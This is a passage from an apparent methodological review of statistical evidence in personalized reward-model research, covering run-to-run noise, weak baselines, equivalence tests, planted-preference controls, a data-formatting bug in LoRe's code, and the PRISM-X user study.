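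Run-to-run variation is large compared with the gains. On Arena, Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.68% and the generic fine-tuned model scored 67.21%. The 5.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8, counting only variation between runs. With five runs per model, the difference would need to be about 2.3 standard errors from zero to be significant, and it is just under 2. At 20% disagreement, including variation from the choice of users and pairs would raise the standard error to about 3.9.

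The PRISM results are better supported. P-GenRM gained 2.1 points over the generic model at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger. The average gain is 2.4, with a standard error of about 1.1 at 20% disagreement, even if none of the error from the shared test pairs cancels. The gain is therefore barely significant. The evaluation may also have used more data than the standard test split, because Zhang and colleagues describe 50 groups of PRISM users with an average of 155 samples per group, or about 7,740 in all. If so, the standard error is closer to 0.9.

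They use the same 50 groups to argue that the model doesn't favour people with common preferences. Accuracy varied between groups from 58% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. A group of the median size, 105 samples, has a standard error of 4.6 points from sampling alone, so chance could account for all of this variation. The results are consistent with equal accuracy but can't rule out a serious disadvantage for a small group. The smallest group had 18 samples and a standard error of about 11 points. Even if accuracy were equal, gains over the generic model could differ, since that model may be better for some groups than for others.

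Zhang and colleagues then used P-GenRM to train chatbots and had three language models rate the personalized quality of the responses from 1 to 5. The trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots averaged 3.32 and 3.35, compared with 3.21 for the better of two untrained chatbots with about 70 billion parameters. The researchers conclude from non-overlapping 95% intervals that the advantage is robust and statistically significant. Those intervals again come from five runs, so they provide little evidence about whether the advantage would hold for other users or prompts. No users rated the responses, so any bias shared by the three rating models would affect every run.

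*PerSPL* goes further than the other papers by computing intervals for the differences between methods. It resamples the differences from five seeds 20,000 times. But if one method wins on all five seeds, every resample shows a gain, so the interval excludes zero. If the differences are normally distributed, such an interval excludes zero about 15% of the time when the methods are equally good on average. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because there are still only five differences.

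In *PerSPL*'s Arena test, the seed also decides which 19 of the 38 users supply training data and which 19 are treated as new. Skywork V2, an off-the-shelf reward model that receives no further training, scored 80.3% on users in the training group and 76.9% on new users. Because it learned nothing about either group, the 3.4-point gap comes entirely from which users fell into each group over the five seeds. That gap is larger than *PerSPL*'s gain of 2.7 to 2.9 points over a generic model trained on the same data. This problem affects comparisons of one method's accuracy between the groups, but not comparisons of different methods within a group.

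In the same Arena results, most methods' scores weight each user equally, but two older methods' scores weight each pair equally. The 38 users supplied different amounts of data, so part of the difference in scores between the two groups of methods could come from the weighting.

### Which model the personalized one has to beat

A per-user gain, as used here, is a gain over a generic model, not over another personalized one. Ryan and colleagues report in their abstract that their prompts improve judge accuracy by 4.4 points on Arena, but this is the gain over a judge with a running list of facts about the user, which is itself personalized. The gain over the default judge is 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues' headline improvement of 2.31 points is the average of four differences from Ryan and colleagues' personalized reward model. The average difference from the generic fine-tuned model is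 3.1 points. Both headline figures are smaller than the gain over a generic model, but a comparison of two personalized methods could also show an improvement when neither beats a generic one.

The default judge is a weak baseline. It scored 56.7% on Arena, the best personalized judge scored 62.0%, and a generic reward model fine-tuned on everyone's choices scored 71.5%. The generic model's gain over the default judge was therefore nearly three times the personalized judge's gain. Some of the personalized judge's gain might also come from learning general preferences. With the largest model, personas alone lowered accuracy on both datasets, and the improvement came from showing the judge examples of the user's past choices. Such examples, from any Arena user, could help a judge predict what Arena users in general prefer.

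A simple control would be to show the judge another user's choices. Ryan and colleagues used this kind of control to check the personas themselves. A language model matched the personas written by the largest model to the right user's stated preferences 56% of the time and to a random user's 46 to 47% of the time. So the personas contain some information about the individual, but we can't tell from this result how much of the accuracy gain comes from that information.

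Zhang and colleagues come close to running the control for accuracy. One version of their model scores responses using the histories of eight similar users instead of the user's own. Its accuracy on PRISM was 57.7%, compared with 65.3% for the version that uses the user's own history. This 7.7-point difference is far larger than the errors from runs and users, so it is good evidence that the model uses information specific to the person. It doesn't show that using the person's history is better than using none, because the wrong history may mislead a model trained to rely on it. The generic fine-tuned model, which sees no history, scored 63.3%.

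*PerSPL* has a different problem with its baseline. Its generic model, trained on the same comparisons as the personalized ones, did worse than the off-the-shelf Skywork model on two of the four benchmarks. On HelpSteer2, where simulated users weigh human ratings of qualities such as correctness, the generic model scored 63.0% and Skywork scored 67.0%. Some of any gain over the generic model therefore comes from avoiding whatever went wrong in its training, so Skywork is the better comparison.

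Even against that model, *PerSPL* gained about 6 points on Reddit TLDR, in which 40 real people compared summaries. If each person supplied at least 50 held-out comparisons, that gain exceeds the minimum detectable gain even at 30% disagreement. This makes it one of the stronger results with real users in these papers, although a well-trained generic model might still close part of the gap. *PerSPL*'s largest test set has 1,000 prompts for each simulated user, so sampling error is small, but the result depends on how well the simulation resembles people.

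*Personalized RewardBench* tests five methods with and without a written description of the user. Accuracy rose with the description in 12 of 15 comparisons for an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The average change was +2.1 points for the larger model and −1.3 for the smaller.

For two of the methods, the version without a description still receives other information about the user, so it isn't generic. Group Preference Optimization, which predicts preferences from a few examples, allows a cleaner comparison because its version without a description receives only the question and the responses. Over all 2,830 pairs, adding the description raised its accuracy by 0.9 points with the larger model and 2.4 points with the smaller. At 20% disagreement, the 2.4-point gain is about the size the benchmark can detect, but both gains compare separately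 trained models, so some of the difference may come from random variation in training.

The benchmark's labels also come from how the responses were written, not from users' choices. The questions are from an online forum, where people described what they wanted to know. For each question, a language model wrote one response that met those requirements and one that avoided them, and annotators confirmed the difference. The labels are therefore very clear, and a model that sees the requirements picks the right response 98 to 99% of the time. The benchmark measures how well a model infers what someone wants to know, which is only part of why people prefer one response over another.

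*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) describes each user's taste as a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions and estimates the weights from 10 to 20 answers. In its human evaluation, people preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. About 66 independent judgements give 80% power to detect a preference this large, although several judgements from one person count for less than the same number from different people.

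The comparison with default responses doesn't show how much of the 67% is due to personalization, because steering GPT-4o with the average user's weights might also beat the default. Comparing that version with the personalized one would measure how much the individual weights add. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that their reward model beat a standard one after only five answers from a new user, but language models simulated the users in that experiment.

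### Settings chosen on the test data

Zhang and colleagues can improve P-GenRM's accuracy by averaging several scores for the same response, some based on the user's own history and others on the histories of similar users. They report that the best of nine settings for this averaging adds a further 3 points. If all nine were equally good, run-to-run variation alone would still put the best about 2.4 points above the average on Arena and about 1 point above it on PRISM.

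Selection therefore explains much of the Arena gain but not the PRISM one. Averaging probably helps, because accuracy rose with the number of scores in nearly the same order on both datasets, which have different users. The evidence that similar users' histories make averaging more efficient is much weaker. On Arena, using 16 scores from the user's own history and eight from similar users was 0.33 points more accurate than using 32 from the user's own history, a difference of less than one pair if the test set had 284 pairs. With 16 scores from similar users instead of eight, accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

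Zhang and colleagues also compared Arena results to decide how much history to use. Accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. They adopted three, arguing that this is the smallest number that can reveal a consistent pattern. It is surprising that accuracy jumped 8 points with the third choice but did not improve with the fourth. Ryan and colleagues saw a steady increase on the same dataset. Repeating the experiment on new users would show whether the jump is real.

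Accuracy can differ between test samples by as much as the reported gains. OpenAI's o3 model, given no information about the user, scored 56.3% on PRISM in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. In a preliminary experiment on 15% of the data, with a simple prompt asking it to reason first, it scored 62.4%. The prompt may account for some of the difference, but a gap of 6 points suggests that accuracies from different subsets or experimental setups can't be compared reliably.

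### Thousands of pairs but only six models

Two of the papers support their claims with correlations between rankings of six models. The sample size for these correlations is six, no matter how many pairs were used to score each model.

*Personalized RewardBench* claims that accuracy on its benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. It ranks six reward models by benchmark accuracy, by how well they choose among 16 responses from a small chatbot, and by how well they train that chatbot. The Spearman correlations between the accuracy ranking and the two practical rankings are 0.26 and 0.37. For PersonalRewardBench, they are between 0.03 and 0.14. With six models, a correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these is distinguishable from zero. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in both practical tests.

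*Personalized RewardBench* cites its narrow Wilson intervals to defend the rankings. These show that each model's accuracy is estimated fairly precisely, but they don't make a correlation across six models more reliable. The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the practical tests use its own questions and requirements.

Training the chatbot adds more noise. With one of the reward models, the trained chatbot scored 0.36 in one subject area and 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two, while the untrained chatbot scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in all three. With results this unstable, repeating the training could change the order of the six models.

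Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to argue that P-GenRM works for new users with little data. They had several reward models rank six language models in each of three subject areas and compared the rankings with a reference ranking. P-GenRM had an average correlation of 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. Correlations between rankings of six items move in steps of 0.057, so the 0.019 difference between the averages is equivalent to one step in one subject area, the smallest difference possible.

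### When repeated results add evidence

These papers mostly claim that personalization helps on average. They can't show which users gained, but a claim about the average doesn't require that. PRISM's 378 test users are enough to detect average gains of 2 to 3 points, but Arena's 89 are not.

Small gains can also become convincing when they recur across datasets. Suppose a method gains 2.5 points on each of three datasets with different users, and each result has a standard error of 1.5. None is significant alone ($p \approx 0.10$), but the average gain has a standard error of only 0.87 ($p \approx 0.004$) because the errors are independent and partly cancel. For this result to be trustworthy, the researchers must report every dataset they tried.

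The errors of results that share test pairs are not independent, so the design effect applies as it does to comparisons from one user. If seven models are tested on the same pairs and their gains have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4, and the seven results are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones.

Ryan and colleagues report that personalization improved their additional judges in 12 of 14 cases (seven models, each tested on two datasets). If the 14 results were independent and personalization made no difference, 12 or more improvements would occur 0.6% of the time. But all seven judges were tested on the same Arena pairs and the same PRISM pairs, so if personal information happens to help on those pairs, most of the judges will improve together. If the judges' results had a correlation of 0.5 within each dataset, 12 or more improvements would occur by chance about 9%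 of the time. The result is still mildly encouraging, particularly on PRISM, where all seven judges improved, by 1.3 points on average.

Zhang and colleagues repeated Ryan and colleagues' comparison of personalized and generic reward models and found a similar pattern, with gains of 0.9 to 2.6 points on Arena and almost no change on PRISM. This makes a coding error in either paper less likely, but it provides little new evidence about users because both papers used the same benchmark. As more papers test on those few hundred Arena pairs and publish the methods that score highest, some of the apparent progress will come from methods that happen to suit those pairs.

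*PerSPL* has the highest average accuracy in all ten columns of its main comparison, but these results amount to fewer than ten separate confirmations. Four columns use simulated users. Another four come from two versions of one Reddit experiment with different amounts of training data, and the last two come from the 38 Arena users. The evidence from real people therefore comes from two datasets with 78 users in total. The Reddit users compared summaries and the Arena users compared chatbot responses, so agreement between the two datasets is stronger evidence than agreement between two columns for the same users.

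## Reading a result that finds no gain from personalization

Suppose a pilot with 50 users and 15 comparisons each finds no significant gain. If the true average gain were 2 percentage points, about four in five such pilots would miss it. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with zero gain. In a pilot this small, they are usually also compatible with a gain of 3 or 4 points.

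A null result is informative only if the data rule out every gain large enough to matter and the method could have found individual preferences with the amount of data it had. Researchers can check the first condition with an equivalence test, and the second by planting an artificial preference in the data and seeing whether the method detects it.

### Excluding gains that would matter

For an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest gain that would matter, say 2 points. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the true gain is at least 2 points and one of the hypothesis that the true loss is at least 2 points. Rejecting both hypotheses is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the gain lies entirely between −2 and 2 points.

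The table applies this to some possible results, with 20% disagreement and a spread of 5 points as in the running example.

| Users × held-out pairs | Measured gain | 90% interval | Significant gain? | Gain of 2 points excluded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 131 × 2 | 0.5 points | −4.1 to 5.1 | No | No |
| 400 × 15 | 0.5 points | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 400 × 15 | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | No |
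| 1,029 × 15 | 1.0 points | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

A paper might describe both of the first two results as "no significant gain", but only the second is good evidence against a useful gain. In the last row, personalization helps, but by too little to matter.

If personalization truly makes no difference on average, a study of 400 users with 15 comparisons each has an 87% chance of passing this test with a 2-point margin. With a 1-point margin, the study cannot pass, because its 90% interval is slightly more than 2 points wide. The margin should reflect the drawbacks of personalization, such as storing data about each person. Researchers have to set it before they see the interval, since otherwise they could pick a margin that contains it.

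Showing equivalence for a single user takes even more data than detecting a gain. With a 5-point margin and 80% power, it requires about 685 held-out comparisons from that user. Equivalence on average also doesn't imply equivalence for each user. If the average gain is zero and the spread across users is 5 points, about a third of users gain more than 2 points and another third lose more than 2.

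### Planting a preference the method should find

An equivalence test applies only to the model tested, so it can't show whether users have no individual tastes or the model failed to learn them. To find out whether the model could have learned them, researchers can add an artificial preference of known size to the data, repeat the whole procedure with the same number of comparisons per user, and see whether personalization now helps.

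The planted preference has to be realistically weak. Suppose one kind of comparison, such as short answers against long ones, makes up 10% of the total, and users split into two equal camps on it. Each user follows their camp's taste in 70% of these comparisons. A generic model can get at most 50% of them right, while a model that knew every user's camp would get 70%, which would raise overall accuracy by 2 points. A real model has to infer the camp from the user's adaptation comparisons, only a tenth of which are relevant.

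| Adaptation comparisons per user | Users assigned to the right camp | Gain achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 67% | 0.7 points |
| 45 | 80% | 1.2 points |
| 225 | 97% | 1.9 points |

With 15 adaptation comparisons, the model achieves about a third of the possible gain. A test on 400 users with 15 held-out comparisons each would detect this smaller gain only about 20% of the time, so the study would usually report that personalization made no difference, even though these users do differ. A planted preference of this size would reveal the problem, but a much stronger one would make the method look more sensitive than it is.

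### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues provide the most detailed null result on personalized reward models. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, builds on an approach that Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, introduced. A pretrained reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, $e(x,y)$, called an embedding. Training finds a few scoring directions that all users share, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. User $u$'s score for a response is then

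$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \omega_u)$$

where $\bar w$ contains the weights that everyone shares and $\omega_u$ contains this user's departures from them. In LoRe, the weights can't be negative. Reward Basis Decomposition allows negative weights, so one user can like what another dislikes even if the model has only one direction.

On the 200 heavy users of Community Alignment, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.0%. Setting every $\omega_u$ to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the improvement came from the shared weights.

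The "±" is a standard deviation across training seeds and numbers of shared directions. It doesn't include variation from the choice of users, because every fit used the same 200 people. The next table estimates which gains an interval would exclude if it included that variation, given about 45 held-out pairs per person.

| Assumptions | Standard error | Average gains excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
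| 5% disagreement, spread of 2 points | 0.27 points | Above 0.5 points |
| 20% disagreement, spread of 5 points | 0.59 points | Above 1.0 points |
| The same, with dependent pairs doubling the noise variance | 0.75 points | Above 1.3 points |

The result comfortably excludes an average gain of 2 points for this model, but it excludes a gain of 1 point only under some assumptions. Fits with a single shared direction add little evidence. In those fits, per-user weights can change a prediction only by reversing all of a user's predictions, which happened in 13 of 1,000 user-fits. The personalized and non-personalized versions disagreed on about 1.3% of pairs, so any gain could be at most about 1.3 points.

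Eldagla and colleagues checked several other explanations. Training penalizes large departures from the shared weights, which might have suppressed real differences, but removing the penalty did not change the result (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). Personalization also produced no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. The group of 37 is too small to be informative, since its minimum detectable gain is almost 4 points at 20% disagreement.

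They also adapted the model to 60 new users, keeping the shared part fixed and learning only each person's departures.

| Pairs used for adaptation | Accuracy with shared weights only | Accuracy after adaptation | Difference, ± standard deviation over seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
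| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adaptation did worse than the shared weights every time, and worst with the fewest pairs, as we would expect if it were fitting noise. But with only 60 users, the standard error is about 1.1 points at 20% disagreement, so the loss with 5 pairs isn't significant either. The shared weights worked as well for these new users as for the people in the training data, and beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points.

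### How strong the planted preferences were

Eldagla and colleagues checked whether their method could find individual preferences in PRISM. They chose a direction in the embedding space and divided users into two groups with opposite tastes along it. They then replaced each real pair's difference along that direction with an artificial one that matched the user's group. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 54% without this planted signal and 83% with it, so 15 pairs can be enough to learn a preference.

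However, the planted preference was very strong. At the weaker of the two strengths tested, it was half as long as a typical difference between two embeddings. With 4,096 dimensions, two embeddings typically differ along a random direction by only about 1/64 of their full difference, so the planted signal was roughly 32 times as large. The model also only had to learn which of two groups each user belonged to. The test included no strengths between zero and this level, so it doesn't show how weak a preference the method could still find.

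A second control used 60 artificial users with more varied tastes. A direction fitted to a user's own choices predicted 91% of that user's held-out choices, compared with 52% for a single direction fitted to everyone. Using another user's direction reduced accuracy by 40 points on average over several runs, whereas the same swap made almost no difference on PRISM and Community Alignment. But each artificial user supplied about 240 pairs, and the researchers left out pairs on which the user was nearly indifferent. Even so, the method matched only about half of these users to their own tastes.

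Neither control combined weak tastes and inconsistent choices with 15 pairs per user, which is the situation in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues write that their controls don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences, and that their null result is about what their method can recover with this representation, model class and data.

### A fault that no significance test would catch

When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code released with LoRe, they found that it stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore reached the reward model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation without learning any user's preferences. After they corrected the formatting, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward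 model.

They also found that the code used the wrong part of the pretrained model as its reference for scoring responses, and corrected this too. They report that, according to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the formatting fault affected the original paper's accuracies. *LoRe* claims in its abstract better accuracy and better generalization to new users on several datasets. Any of those results that used the faulty preprocessing need to be rerun. In the corrected comparison on Community Alignment, LoRe scored about 3 points below the pretrained model. It fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but predicted only 61% of held-out ones.

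Significance tests measure how much a result could vary by chance, and this result hardly varied. The same punctuation appeared in the held-out data, so testing on that data didn't help. With PRISM's 15,754 held-out pairs, a 95% interval around 98% would extend about 0.2 percentage points either side, and adding users would have narrowed it without correcting the error.

Other checks could have exposed the fault. An accuracy of 98% is suspicious, since people's own choices aren't that consistent. A generic model trained on the same files could have used the same punctuation, so the apparent gain from personalization should have mostly disappeared. Researchers could also randomly swap which response counts as preferred and retrain the model. Accuracy should fall to 50%, but here it would have stayed near 98%, because the punctuation would follow the new labels. This test works only if the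 swap comes before the formatting step, because otherwise the brackets stay with the originally rejected responses and accuracy falls to 50% despite the fault.

### Personalized and pooled chatbots judged by their users

*PRISM-X* tested personalization on the people who had supplied the training data. Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back after about two years, and 530 took part. Each talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. These were the off-the-shelf, pooled and personalized models mentioned earlier, plus an off-the-shelf model with a description of the user in its prompt. The personalized chatbot was trained on the same PRISM preferences as the pooled one but also learned a short numerical code for each user.

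Participants rated both trained chatbots clearly higher than the off-the-shelf one, the pooled chatbot by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale and the personalized chatbot by 5.8. The effect of individual personalization is the difference between these two gains. The intervals below come from the paper's standard errors, except the win rate's, which the paper reports directly.

| Measure | Personalized against pooled | 95% interval |
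| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of being the favourite after one response | 1.12 times as high | 1.00 to 1.25 |
| Odds of being ranked first after the conversation | 1.06 times as high | 0.95 to 1.18 |
| Win rate when compared directly | 51% | 49% to 53% |
| Rating out of 100 | 1.5 points higher | 0.1 to 2.8 |
| Hypothetical weekly price | $0.10 higher | $0.00 to $0.19 |

Of these measures, only the rating difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More usefully, the study rules out a win rate above about 53% and a rating gain above about 2.6 points, so individual personalization added less than pooled training did. The two chatbots would count as equivalent if the smallest difference worth having were 5 rating points, but the result would be inconclusive if it were 2 points.

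These limits apply only to this method and these participants, and the rating difference depends heavily on how technical errors are handled. Such errors affected about 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled chatbot had more of them than the others. Kirk and colleagues repeated their analysis with six ways of handling the errors, and subtracting the pooled chatbot's advantage from the personalized chatbot's gives very different results across the six.

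| Treatment of errors | Personalized minus pooled rating |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore them | 4.0 points |
| Adjust for any error | 2.9 points |
| Adjust separately for errors in the first turn and later ones (main analysis) | 1.5 points |
| Remove conversations with errors | 0.9 points |
| Remove every trial that contained an error | 0.7 points |
| Remove every participant who had an error | 0.4 points |

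The personalized chatbot's advantage over the off-the-shelf model stays at about 6 points throughout, so the paper's main finding is robust. Its advantage over the pooled chatbot depends on how the data are analyzed. When only error-free trials count, that advantage is about 0.7 points with a standard error of about 0.7, which is not significant. Adjusting the main analysis for response length also reduces it to 0.7 points.

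The main analysis's standard error is also too small if the true difference between the two chatbots varies across people. If that difference had a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the standard error would rise from 0.68 to about 0.77, and the 1.5-point difference would just miss significance. The odds ratio for the choice after one response is more stable. It stays at about 1.12 after removing error-affected trials or adjusting for length, so a small individual benefit is still plausible.

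Simulated users are a poor way to measure a difference this small. When GPT-4o simulated each participant and ranked the real conversations, it got the broad ordering right but ranked the pooled chatbot above the personalized one. It picked the same favourite as the real person in only 40% of trials.

### Why measured gains might be small

One possible reason for finding no gain is that people's tastes don't differ much on these comparisons. When returning participants were shown what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This shows that stated preferences are stable, but many people could share the same ones.

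Disagreement between people doesn't settle this either. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found only moderate agreement among trained annotators judging personalized responses, and correlations of about 0.3 between reward models' predictions and human ratings. Annotators might disagree because their tastes differ or because each would answer differently on another day.

Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again, some weeks later, would separate these explanations. Let $q_u$ be the probability that user $u$ picks the first response in a pair. Averaged over pairs that many users judge,

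$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement with others} = 2\,\text{Var}(q_u)$$

where the variance is across users. If people agree with themselves 75% of the time and with others 65%, the variance is 0.05, so $q_u$ has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. That would be substantial individual difference. If the two rates are equal, people have no stable differences on those pairs for a model to learn. The calculation doesn't involve a reward model, so a poor model or too little adaptation data can't affect it.

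Noisy judgements alone would shrink a gain but not remove it. If users chose at random 30% of the time, a 3-point gain would become 2.1 points. Noise is more harmful during adaptation, because the model may learn the wrong preference from a few inconsistent choices.

If a shortage of training comparisons explains the lack of gain, gains should grow as users supply more. Eldagla and colleagues found no growth with up to 50 adaptation pairs, or among the users with at least 200 pairs. More data from each user therefore seems unlikely to help much for Community Alignment and this kind of model. A shortage remains a plausible explanation for PRISM, where users supplied far less data. Ryan and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose with more adaptation data on Chatbot Arena.

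The model may also be unable to represent the ways users' preferences differ. Reward Basis Decomposition can use only the differences between responses that its embeddings preserve. Those embeddings come from a reward model trained to give a response the same score for every user, so they may omit details on which people disagree. The planted preferences can't test this because the researchers defined them within the embedding space, so the embeddings were certain to contain them. A better test would plant preferences in the text, for example by having artificial users choose responses that contain a worked example, and then run every step from the embedding onwards.

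Results from other models give some support to this explanation. P-GenRM, which reads a user's past choices as text, gained about 2.4 points over a generic model on PRISM. But adjusting for the pairs its benchmark filtered out, as in the last section, reduces the gain to about 0.8 points, which is small enough to be compatible with a null result on unfiltered data. Comparing both kinds of model on the same users and pairs would show whether the model class matters.

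Kirk and colleagues suggest another reason for the small difference in their experiment. Different people ask about different things, so a model trained on pooled data can learn which responses suit each kind of question and, indirectly, the kind of person who asks it. A per-user code would then add little, even though people differ. If this is right, personalization should help more when people with different tastes ask the same question. Researchers could test this by having many users judge the same large set of prompts and comparing the gain on those prompts with the gain on prompts that users wrote themselves.
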